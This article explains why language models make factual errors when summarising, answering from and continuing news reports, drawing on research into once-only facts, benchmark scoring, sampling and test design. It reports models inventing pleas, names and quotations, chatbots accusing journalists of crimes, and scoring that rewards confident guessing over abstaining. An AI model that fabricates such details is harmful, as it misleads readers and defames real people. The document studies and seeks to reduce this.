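# Factual errors when language models summarise and continue news reports

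## Three tasks: summarising a report, answering from reports, and continuing one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. News organisations, search engines and chatbots use these models to shorten articles, answer questions about current events and draft copy. The prose is usually fluent, but whether its names, dates, quotations and legal details are right depends a good deal on the text the model had to work from.

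Language models predict text in units called tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the step. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on 8 million web pages to predict the next word from all the previous words (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Developers now add further stages. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two: training on instructions paired with good responses, and then training to raise a score that stands in for human preferences. These stages turn what the survey calls a completion machine into a model that follows requests.

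A model's training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, the training cutoff. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a cutoff of September 2023 that is asked when the latest Summer Olympics took place and answers Tokyo, 2021. By the end of 2024 the right answer was Paris. Most of what people want to know from the news happened after the cutoff, and the usual remedy is retrieval. Software looks up documents, on the web or in an archive, and places them in the model's input before it answers, without changing the model itself.

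### What the model has to go on

In summarising, the model receives the whole article and must write a shorter version. Everything it needs is in the input, so any mistake lies in how it handles the text. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an invented example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In the original story, TechCorp reports revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, and its chief executive blames supply chains. In the faulty summary, TechCorp exceeds expectations and the chief executive praises its strong performance. The revenue figure is correct, which makes the reversal easier to miss.

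To answer from reports, a system starts with a question and has to find the documents, so more can go wrong than in summarising. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), a current example, covers 14 days of factual questions about emerging news, put to commercial chatbots across six regions. The search may miss the relevant report or return an outdated one. Even with perfect retrieval, Liu and colleagues point out, a model may misinterpret the documents or fail to resolve a conflict between them, or between a document and what the model learned in training. Such conflicts are common in news archives. For example, a report on Monday that police are holding a suspect and a report on Thursday that they have released him can both be correct, but if someone asks on Friday whether he is in custody, the model should use Thursday's report.

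In the continuing task, the model receives the opening of a real article and writes a continuation. Liang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *UHGEval*, set this task with articles from Chinese news websites. They gave five models the beginning of each article with no further instruction and held back the rest to check the continuations against. They chose articles from 2015 to 2017 because the models' training data would probably cover the major events of those years. For an article published after its training cutoff, a model without retrieval has only the opening and a general sense of how such articles go.

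Continuation also happens outside the laboratory, for example when a reporter types two sentences into a writing tool and asks it to finish the draft.

### Faithful and factual

An output is faithful if the source text in the model's input supports it, and factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source supports it. An output can be either one without the other. In everyday use, "accuracy" covers both, which is usually harmless because most articles are mostly right.

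Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found a neat case in a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election. One system's summary had "2016" in it all the same, and so did the summary by the BBC's own journalist. The year is correct and the article lacks it, so the detail is factual without being faithful. (The same machine summary also renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and had him seeking the Labour nomination.)

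Conversely, if an article gives a 34-year-old man's age as 43, a summary that repeats 43 is faithful but false, and comparing it with the article won't reveal the error. A model may instead correct its source. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but the wrong answer to the question. An editor might welcome a summarising tool that silently corrected such errors, but the tool could also change something that was already correct.

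Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary should be allowed to add facts from outside the article if they are true and improve the summary. A good match report, for example, draws on knowledge of the game. Maynez and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers had reached no consensus on this. Their own data gave reason for caution, since over 90% of the details that systems had added from outside the article were wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, so the figure is little guide to current ones. But a true addition still looks the same as a false one, so somebody has to check both.

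These failures are usually called hallucinations. In the broad sense, a hallucination is any statement presented as fact that is false or that the source does not support. Older papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source, as when one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" although the article described him as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks, like the "2016". Bang and colleagues keep both terms but judge extrinsic hallucinations against the model's training data. By their definition, the outdated answer about Tokyo is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. This distinction makes sense for someone repairing a model, but a newspaper that printed the answer would still need to correct it.

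Liu and colleagues try to resolve this confusion by asking test designers to state what the output should match (a document, a collection of documents or the real world), how much of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Once these choices are fixed, each claim in an output can be judged true, false or unknown. T(x, c) is the verdict on claim c in a response to input x, and an output contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one of its claims.

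In their example, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is correct about the real world, but it is a hallucination when measured against the passage.

Liu and colleagues label a claim "unknown" when nothing can settle it, and they do not automatically count it as hallucinated. Maynez and colleagues told their annotators to mark any span that the article did not support. A summary with many uncheckable details could therefore pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so a "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

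### Why a continuation is different

Maynez and colleagues remark in passing that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text". A continuation has to go beyond its opening, so almost every specific statement in it will lack support in the input. Whether this lack of support is a fault depends on what the text is for.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Guardian tried it out. According to BetaNews' *Fake news*, the program continued the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* plausibly, and it continued a news story with fake quotes from politicians. It performed the same operation both times, but readers don't expect a novel to record real events, while a quotation in a news report is supposed to be what the person said. Some definitions of hallucination reflect this difference. *HAD* (2025), a scheme for classifying hallucinations, explicitly excludes artistic and creative fiction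 from its "fact fabrication" category. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, allows for a grey zone in which invention is welcome, as in creative writing or brainstorming, but news is well outside that zone. Liang and colleagues chose news for their test because so little invention is acceptable in it, and they note that fabricated copy is worse than useless to journalists, who lose time checking and correcting it.

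Invented news can also read like real news. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes an experiment in which models wrote articles to go with 25 real headlines and subtitles from the website newser.com. For each model, about 80 people in the United States judged whether a person or a machine had written the articles. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time for the largest version of GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. The paper points out that the model had no access to the facts behind the headlines. The article that people found hardest to identify described a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% of judgements on it were correct. It included a membership figure, a date for an earlier schism and repeated attributions to *The Washington Post*, which the model could not consult. The experiment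 did not score the articles for accuracy, but it shows that writing style gives readers little help in spotting invented facts.

A model can fairly be criticised for inventing details when it continues a news report, even though the user asked for new text. Invention is fine in a story, but in a news report the model could have left a detail out or said that it was unknown instead of guessing, which researchers call abstention. It can still add new text without making up a quotation, for example by explaining what a charge means or giving background that it has good grounds for.

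A good continuation also doesn't have to reproduce the original article. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, train models by scoring their continuations of existing documents. Under their instructions for judging factual accuracy, the judge treats the human-written continuation as correct and looks for inaccuracies and impossible statements in the model's version, ignoring its style and narrative flow. A continuation can therefore use different wording without being marked down, though it might be marked down for stating a different fact.

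### A made-up court report

The following report is made up, including the court and the defendant. Its opening reads:

> A 34-year-old man appeared at Northfield Crown Court on Tuesday charged with burglary of a pharmacy.

And this is the remainder:

> Daniel Marsh pleaded not guilty and left court on bail. He will stand trial on 9 September.

A model that summarises the full report has the name, plea, bail decision and trial date in its input, and only has to avoid mixing them up. A system that answers the question "How did the man accused of the pharmacy burglary plead?" has to find this report, or a later one if he has since changed his plea. A model that continues the report from its opening has none of these four details, which are most of what a reader would want from the story.

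Courts also keep these details on record. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the criminal courts of England and Wales, sets out what their staff must tell journalists who ask about an ongoing case in its *Jurisdictional guidance to support media access to courts and tribunals* (2026). The list includes each alleged offence and any plea, the court's decisions at public hearings, including those about bail, the dates of public hearings, and the defendant's identity, age and address. A reporter who missed the hearing can get all of this with a phone call, but it can't be inferred from the opening sentence, because neither Marsh's age nor the mention of pharmacies determines the plea.

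A model can still guess the more likely plea. The guilty-plea rate for theft offences, the group in which official statistics count burglary, is 71% according to the Sentencing Academy's *Guilty Pleas*. A program that wrote "pleaded guilty" after every opening of this type would be right fairly often, but it would be wrong about Marsh. Since a guilty plea leads to sentencing, the continuation would then naturally give a sentence or a date for one and leave out the trial in September. The model has no similarly likely guess for the name, because "Daniel Marsh" is one of an enormous number of names that would fit the sentence equally well.

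In a real report the defendant would be a real person, and the false version would say that he had admitted a burglary he denies. *HAD* has a separate category, "fictional attribution", for made-up claims and quotations about people and things that exist. A wrong name would usually identify another real person as the accused burglar, since most plausible names belong to someone. Even the right name can be a problem in youth court cases, where HMCTS tells its staff that they may give a journalist the defendant's name and address but must remind the journalist that these details cannot be published. If a continuation guessed such a name correctly, it would be factual but, in most circumstances, unlawful to print.

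## Why models fill in details they do not have

A model given only the opening about the pharmacy burglary will usually go on to name the defendant, although his name is not in the input. This has several causes, starting with how the model learned to write.

### The pattern of a court report

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. It easily learns the pattern of court reports because it sees thousands of them, and nearly every one gives the defendant's name and age early on, then the charge. Reports of finished cases end with the sentence imposed. But the name changes from report to report, and the words before it rarely reveal it, so the model can learn only that a name belongs there and roughly how common each name is.

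OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses photographs of pets to illustrate the difference between patterns a model can learn and details it cannot infer. A program can learn to label the photographs "cat" or "dog" because cats and dogs look different. If it had to label them with the pets' birthdays, it would keep making mistakes however advanced it was, because a photograph doesn't show when a pet was born. Spelling follows rules, and large models seldom get it wrong. Defendants' names are more like the birthdays, because a model usually can't work them out from the other details in a news report.

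The training text doesn't mark statements as true or false. It also probably contains few news reports in which the reporter admits to missing a detail. A reporter who missed a defendant's plea, for example, normally leaves it out of the story.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues formalised this intuition as a theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which builds on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They published a revised version of the 2025 paper in *Nature* in April 2026.

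The argument starts by comparing writing with marking. Take all the plausible texts on some subject and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now set a quiz in which each item is, with equal chance, a valid text or a randomly chosen error, and the task is to say which. Any language model can take this quiz: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

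error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and pretraining tends to push it towards zero. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. When nothing separates the true statement from the false ones, answering the quiz is like tossing a coin. The error rate on the quiz is then close to one half, so the error rate in writing is close to one.

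How often does that happen? Kalai and colleagues answer with an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one the sample lacks altogether. Suppose 20% of the burglary reports in the training data concern cases that appear nowhere else in it. Then roughly 20% of further reports from the same sources will concern cases that the data does not contain, and for those the model has learned only the pattern. In the theorem, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. With a probability of at least 99%,

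error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The paper uses birthdays as an example. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure leaves out the smaller terms, which matter when there is little data. With 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% for 100 million training examples but about 8% for one million.

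The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that the test questions come from the same mix as the training data, and that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Real data contains errors, which would probably raise the model's error rate. The assumption about random answers is harder to apply to court news. Names and hearing dates are much like birthdays because they have many wrong alternatives. A plea of guilty or not guilty has only one, so 2/|E| equals 2 and the theorem's minimum error rate falls below zero, which makes it uninformative.

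For names and dates, though, local court news looks like a bad case. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) mention obituaries and town meeting notes as sources where a fact may appear only once, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper. A murder trial that every national outlet covers leaves hundreds of copies of the defendant's name and the verdict, while the pharmacy burglary may leave a single report in a weekly paper. A model should therefore invent more about the burglary, but how much more is unknown, because neither version of the paper measures the share of court news facts that appear only once. If a hearing took place after the training cutoff, the training data contains no reports of it, so the model can't have learned its details.

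Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models hallucinate more when more of their training facts appear only once. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of once-only facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It rose half as fast as the share partly because calibration got worse, and the lower bound on hallucination is the share of once-only facts minus miscalibration. In larger language models that they trained further on biographies, hallucination also rose with the share of once-only facts, but the relationship varied too much between models to serve as a formula.

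Repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. Kalai and colleagues point out that models are notorious for inventing references to books and academic papers, even though real ones are mentioned in many places. They attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

The theorem applies to models that have only been pretrained. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, so later training could in principle teach a model to leave out details it does not have. Kalai and colleagues think the way developers score their models keeps this training from fully working.

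Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. If the test deducts L points for a wrong answer, the average becomes p − (1 − p)L, and guessing scores better only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

Suppose a test includes questions about the plea and the trial date in the Northfield case. Based on the guilty-plea rate for theft offences, the answer "guilty" has a 71% chance of being right. If the trial is equally likely to fall on any of the roughly 250 working days in a year, a guessed date has about a 1 in 250 chance.

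| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing the plea | Average score for guessing the date | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.99 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.16 | −2.98 | 0 |
| 9 | −1.90 | −8.96 | 0 |

If a test does not penalise wrong answers, even a guess at a date that is very unlikely to be right can raise a model's score and cannot lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10, on which saying "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers use such scores to help choose data, methods and finished models.

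Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect on rankings. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead, with −4.8 points per hundred questions to o4-mini's −56.2.

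"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, which it calls an open rubric. The model might read, for example, that it loses three points for an error and should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The paper recommends changing existing benchmarks in this way, on the grounds that developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

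They then tested whether an open rubric, which states the penalty for a wrong answer, would make a known remedy look worth adopting. The remedy has a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. When the rubric stated a penalty of one point, the remedy raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The three other models they tested, from Google, xAI and Anthropic, showed the same pattern. Stating the penalty helped but did not stop overconfident answers. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

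A news continuation is harder to score than a quiz because a reader may not notice a missing detail. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the system grading a model's answers gives higher scores to long, confident ones, training will push the model to fabricate details, and that using another language model as the grader makes this worse. Such a grader would probably score a short continuation that stuck to what the opening supports lower than a fuller one with an invented plea and quotation.

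### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that Kalai and colleagues have misidentified the cause. They attribute the errors to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer computes the next token and has no separate mechanism for withholding an answer. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, so a low probability does not mean the model has recognised that it lacks the answer. A model trained to write "I don't know" has learned another phrase to produce in certain contexts. Their remedy is an outside program, the Licensing Oracle, which checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks the answer if the claim fails. In their experiments, it stopped every false answer.

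That result shows that a checker works where somebody has already compiled the right answers. It doesn't rule out a model learning when to abstain, and the SimpleQA figures suggest that GPT-5-mini has partly learned to do so. When told to make its best guess every time, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Without that instruction, it answered only 36.8% of the questions. If it had picked those at random, it would have got about 8% of the whole set right, but it got 16.0%. It abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, without using an outside checker.

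A weaker form of the objection still holds. GPT-5-mini still gave more wrong answers than right ones, and better scoring cannot supply a name that the model never saw. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats incentives as amplifying a baseline of errors that have other causes, which fits this evidence better than either extreme. The evidence for incentives is also incomplete. Kalai and colleagues show that common scores favour guessing, but their experiment changed the instructions and scoring of finished models and did not compare models trained under different scoring rules.

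Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive either. If a search for the Northfield case finds nothing, a test without penalties still pays for a guess.

### Random choice of words

After a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, the software picks one. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, tends to produce repetitive text. A popular alternative is nucleus sampling, also called top-p. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws one at random, weighted by probability.

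Suppose that after the words "jailed for" a model gives "two" a probability of 40%, "three" 25%, "four" 15% and "five" 10%, and spreads the remaining 10% across many other words. If p is 0.9, the software chooses among those four numbers, and will write something other than "two" in five cases out of nine. All four read equally well, but at most one matches the jail term the judge imposed.

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this randomness reduces factual accuracy. Its test, FactualityPrompts, gives a model a true or a false sentence to continue and compares the continuation with Wikipedia, ignoring continuations that contain no checkable facts. One measure, named-entity error, is the share of named entities in the output (people, places, organisations and so on) that don't appear in the relevant Wikipedia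 article. The other, the entailment ratio, is the share of continuations that a second model judges to follow from the closest-matching Wikipedia sentences. A continuation that is merely compatible with those sentences doesn't count.

They tested five models, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These are the results for the smallest and largest after true sentences, with p set to 0.9 for nucleus sampling:

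| Model and method | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million, nucleus | 63.69% | 0.94% | 0.58% |
| 126 million, greedy | 48.55% | 8.36% | 59.06% |
| 530 billion, nucleus | 33.30% | 11.80% | 0.13% |
| 530 billion, greedy | 20.85% | 31.94% | 15.88% |

Increasing model size roughly halved the entity error, and greedy decoding reduced it further but made the text more repetitive. Every model made more errors when given false sentences.

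Neither measure directly counts false statements. The entity test misses real names in the wrong role and wrongly flags correct names that the Wikipedia article omits. Lee and colleagues compared both measures with human verdicts on 200 continuations. The correlations were strong against one author's careful verdicts (−0.77 for entity error, 0.81 for entailment), but weakened to −0.46 and 0.47 against a majority vote that included two ordinary annotators.

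Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does most harm late in a sentence. "Samuel Witwer's father is" commits the writer to nothing, but the next few words make the sentence true or false. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the group of candidate tokens as a sentence goes on:

pₜ = max{ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹}

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast p shrinks, and ω is a floor that preserves some variety. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the value is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth. It reaches the floor at the twelfth token and returns to 0.9 at the start of each sentence. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, these settings cut entity error from 52.4% to 42.1%. Greedy decoding reached 39.9%, but with over four times as much repetition.

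They also put the title of the Wikipedia article in front of each training sentence, to make clear who "he" or "she" referred to, and trained the model to predict only the second half of each sentence. Together with the new sampling method, these changes lowered the largest model's error rate to 14.5%.

The models date from 2022 and were tested on subjects that have Wikipedia articles, so the percentages are little guide to how current systems handle news. But even with greedy decoding, which makes no random draws, a fifth of the named entities failed the test. When a fact is missing altogether, removing randomness only makes the model repeat the same guess. Getting "pleaded guilty" in all ten runs of the Northfield opening shows only which plea the model rates as most likely.

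### Names that occur together

Lee and colleagues found many mix-ups between similar names among the errors that remained under greedy decoding. For example, the largest model credited the story behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar novels. Lee and colleagues explain such errors as wrong links between names that appear in similar contexts in different parts of the training data.

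A reporter who covers one court for ten years has a byline on hundreds of stories about assaults and frauds, far more than mention any single defendant. A human reader knows that the name under the headline belongs to the writer, but a model has to learn this from the page layout, which may be lost when software converts web pages to plain text. The model then has a strong link between the name and the crimes but little evidence about the person's role. Chatbots have accused journalists of crimes that the journalists had only reported on.

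Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, tried to trace errors back to their origin. They collected about 150,000 outputs from 14 models and, for a selection of the hallucinations, searched large, widely used collections of training text. They sorted what they found into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data, but the model produced something else.
- Type B: the training data contained the wrong fact, or the model took a fact out of context.
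- Type C: the data contained neither the correct fact nor the wrong one, and the model over-generalised.

The mix of error types varied with the task. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was often in the data (Type A). When they named software packages that don't exist, those exact names were often in the data (Type B).

Court errors can fall under any of the three types. If a model reports a conviction after a much-covered acquittal, the error is Type A. If it repeats an early report that named the wrong suspect, the error is Type B, and correcting the data would help. An invented name in the Northfield continuation would normally be Type C. The confused byline is harder to classify because it is a fact out of context, which makes it Type B, but the correct information was also there. A newsroom can rarely identify the type itself, since it would need to search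 the model's training data.

### Do newer models abstain more?

Some models decline to answer instead of guessing, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions. It also shows that abstaining can reduce hallucinations. Two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave descriptions that matched the subject equally often (38.8%), but Llama abstained more and hallucinated in 30.0% of cases, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

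There is no steady trend across the industry, however, in how often models decline to answer. The scores that Kalai and colleagues report for ordinary SimpleQA imply that Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about 33% of questions, GPT-5 on 7%, Grok 4 on 4% and Gemini 3 Pro on 1%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which tested models on invented software packages, reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 1.3%. According to the website Live in the Future, the testing company Artificial Analysis found GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, to be the most accurate model yet on its knowledge benchmark, at 57%, but gave it a hallucination rate of 86%, which means that when it did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Chatbots that search the web now refuse fewer news questions than they once did.

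The wording of a request also affects how often models invent details. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked mostly older, freely downloadable models about things that don't exist. They hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether such a thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, apparently because the second question implies that there is something to explain. The opening of a news report similarly implies that there is more of the story to tell. *PhantomBench* also found that the models that abstained most on invented things tended to abstain more on real ones.

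The most encouraging result comes from a very small test. In *MonperrusBench*, the software researcher Monperrus (2026) asked a range of models for a biography of himself and marked the answers from his own knowledge. He gives the number of models as 29, but his full table lists 33. Thirteen of those, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, invented nothing. Others gave him a false birth year, awards he never won or an interest in photography. Grok 4 made nine errors, even though he had turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it.

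Each model wrote only one biography, so its score is weak evidence of how often it makes errors. A model that makes mistakes in half of all biographies would still have an even chance of a perfect score. Larger and newer models did not always make fewer errors. GPT-4o-mini made none, while the larger GPT-4o made two and the newer Gemini 3 Pro made four. Monperrus counted errors per answer, which gave longer answers more room for errors, and the longest answer was eight times as long as the shortest. GPT-5-nano wrote the shortest and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest and made at least ten. Monperrus considers himself typical of people who are not famous, but a researcher's name, employer and publications appear on many web pages, whereas a man charged with burgling a pharmacy may appear on only one.

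## Building a continuation test from real articles

A continuation test gives a model the opening of a real article, hides the rest and compares the model's continuation with it. There appears to be no published test of this kind for models released in 2025 or 2026. The large recent tests set other tasks. *NewsBench* (2026) and *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* both put questions to systems that can search the web. *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025) comes closer, because its models write whole articles from incomplete first-hand material, but they can also search for background. FactualityPrompts does use continuations, but it checks them against Wikipedia, which has no page on most court hearings. Anyone who wants to know how a current model continues a court report therefore has to build the test, using a newspaper archive and access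 to the model. Most of the work is in making a few choices that can greatly change the result.

### Choosing the articles

The test needs articles from both before and after the training cutoff. A model may continue an older article from memory, but any correct details it adds to a newer one must come from the opening, from earlier coverage or from a guess. The newer articles matter more to newsrooms, which write about today's events. The gap in scores between the two groups gives an idea of how much memory contributes to a good score.

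A model's knowledge of the news can drop off months before its published cutoff. In *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo took weekly news quizzes without any documents to consult. Its accuracy dropped sharply for news from about March 2023, although its reported cutoff was December 2023. It is therefore safer to leave a wide gap between the two groups of articles. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (Freeman, Rippe and colleagues, 2024) used one group of *New York Times* articles that ended in December 2022 and another that began in July 2024. Both groups should come from the same newspapers and sections, or a change in the kind of story could look like an effect of memory. Web search has to be off, because otherwise the model may find the article.

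Some facts in a new article have been reported before. If newspapers named a man when police arrested him in spring, a model may have learned his name from those reports before it is asked to continue an article about his court appearance in autumn. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), a test of how well models forecast events, avoids such facts by looking for questions that the article answers but that nobody could have answered with certainty from articles available a week earlier. A tester can mark facts that were already reported and score them separately.

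A test for a local paper should include local stories, because national stories leave far more copies in the training data and a test made only of them would overstate the model's accuracy on local news. Crime and court stories should have their own score, because an overall average would hide how the model does on them. That group should include enough not-guilty pleas, acquittals and dropped cases to score each separately, so that a model can't score well by always writing "pleaded guilty". It is also wise to leave out youth cases and keep the outputs private, since many outputs will contain false statements about real people.

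A reasonable first test might have 200 articles, half of them court reports, with each half divided equally between local and national and between old and new. That makes eight groups of 25. If the model makes a serious error in about half the articles in one group, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is roughly 30% to 70%. At the same error rate across all 100 court reports, the interval is roughly 40% to 60%. Such a test would reveal a large difference between two models but could easily miss a small one.

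### Deciding where to cut

News reports usually put the most important facts first, so a long opening leaves only minor details for the model to invent, while a very short one leaves nearly everything. Liang and colleagues used openings of about 100 Chinese characters, leaving more than 600 characters of each article.

Ishihara and Takahashi (2024), in *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models*, split articles from the Japanese newspaper group Nikkei at the paywall. They gave models the free part of each article, which was the first 200 words or half the article, whichever was shorter. They then compared the output with the start of the subscriber-only part. This method is appealing because the publisher has already decided which part is worth putting behind the paywall.

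A cut at a fixed length usually falls in the middle of a sentence. Only 25 of Ishihara and Takahashi's 1,000 openings ended with a punctuation mark. In a court report, this can change what the test measures. An opening that stops at "Marsh pleaded" nearly forces the model to choose a plea, while one that stops after the sentence about the charge lets it write about something else. Cutting at the end of a sentence is the better default because it is closer to what happens when a reporter asks for help with a draft. Cutting at "pleaded" is useful for a separate test of pleas.

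Before running any model, the tester should list the facts in the remainder of the article and cross out any that the opening reveals. For example, "He will be sentenced next month" reveals a conviction. The headline may reveal it too, in which case the tester must also remove the headline.

### Wording the instruction

Liang and colleagues collected their continuations without giving an instruction. Most people who use a writing tool do give one, and its wording can determine whether an invented detail counts as an error. *OpenTuringBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, has models write news articles from a headline, a category and a date. The prompt calls for accuracy but also includes an instruction to replace placeholders with "contextually appropriate and fictitious details", so a model that makes up a witness's name is following instructions.

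Examples in the prompt also matter. To score finished models on continuation, Liang and colleagues used an instruction with a sample continuation about two Tang dynasty tomb inscriptions. The sample includes the size of one stone (47 centimetres each way) and the words carved on its cover. A model that copies this style will probably add equally precise details to other stories, even when it has no such information about them.

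It is best to run the same openings under three instructions:

| Instruction | What the model receives | What a wrong plea would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bare continuation | The opening and a request to continue it | The model invents by default |
| Permission to omit | The same, plus a statement that it may leave out unknown details or say that they are unknown | The model invents even when it has a clear alternative |
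| Notes supplied | The opening and the reporter's notes on the remainder | The model mishandles facts it was given |

For the Northfield report, the notes might read "Daniel Marsh, not guilty, bail, trial 9 September". If a model invents pleas under the bare instruction but not under the other two, the prompt needs improving. If it still gets them wrong when given the notes, the newsroom has a more serious problem. Errors made with the notes may also be of a different kind. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three tools on a set of documents and found that most errors were overconfident interpretations, with few invented names or numbers.

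All three versions should set the same maximum length, since a longer text has more room for errors. The tester should count correct details as well as wrong ones, because a model allowed to omit details can avoid every error by writing two sentences too vague to publish.

### Sampling several outputs

The same opening can produce a different plea each time, so one output per article is not enough. Liang and colleagues scored finished models with settings that kept the output nearly constant, including a temperature of 0.1. (Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens; at zero it always picks the most likely one.) These settings make a test easier to repeat, but a newsroom that wants to know what its reporters will see should use the tool's normal settings and generate perhaps five outputs per article.

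A model that gives a defendant five different names in five continuations is probably guessing, but giving the same name five times, or the same plea ten times, doesn't prove that it knows the answer.

Five outputs from one opening tend to resemble each other, so they are worth less than outputs from five different openings. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent outputs to which they are equivalent:

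effective sample = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of articles, k the number of outputs for each, and ρ how similar the outputs for one article are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same result every time). With 100 court reports, five outputs each and ρ = 0.5, the 500 outputs give about as much information as 167 independent ones. No number of outputs per article could raise that figure above 200, so adding articles helps more than adding outputs. More articles also mean more marking, and 200 articles with three instructions and five outputs each already produce 3,000 texts to mark.

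### Checking for memorised text

A model that reproduces the hidden remainder of an article word for word has memorised the article, so its output is little evidence of how it would handle a new one. The usual way to check for memorisation is to find the longest unbroken run of characters or words that the output shares with the remainder.

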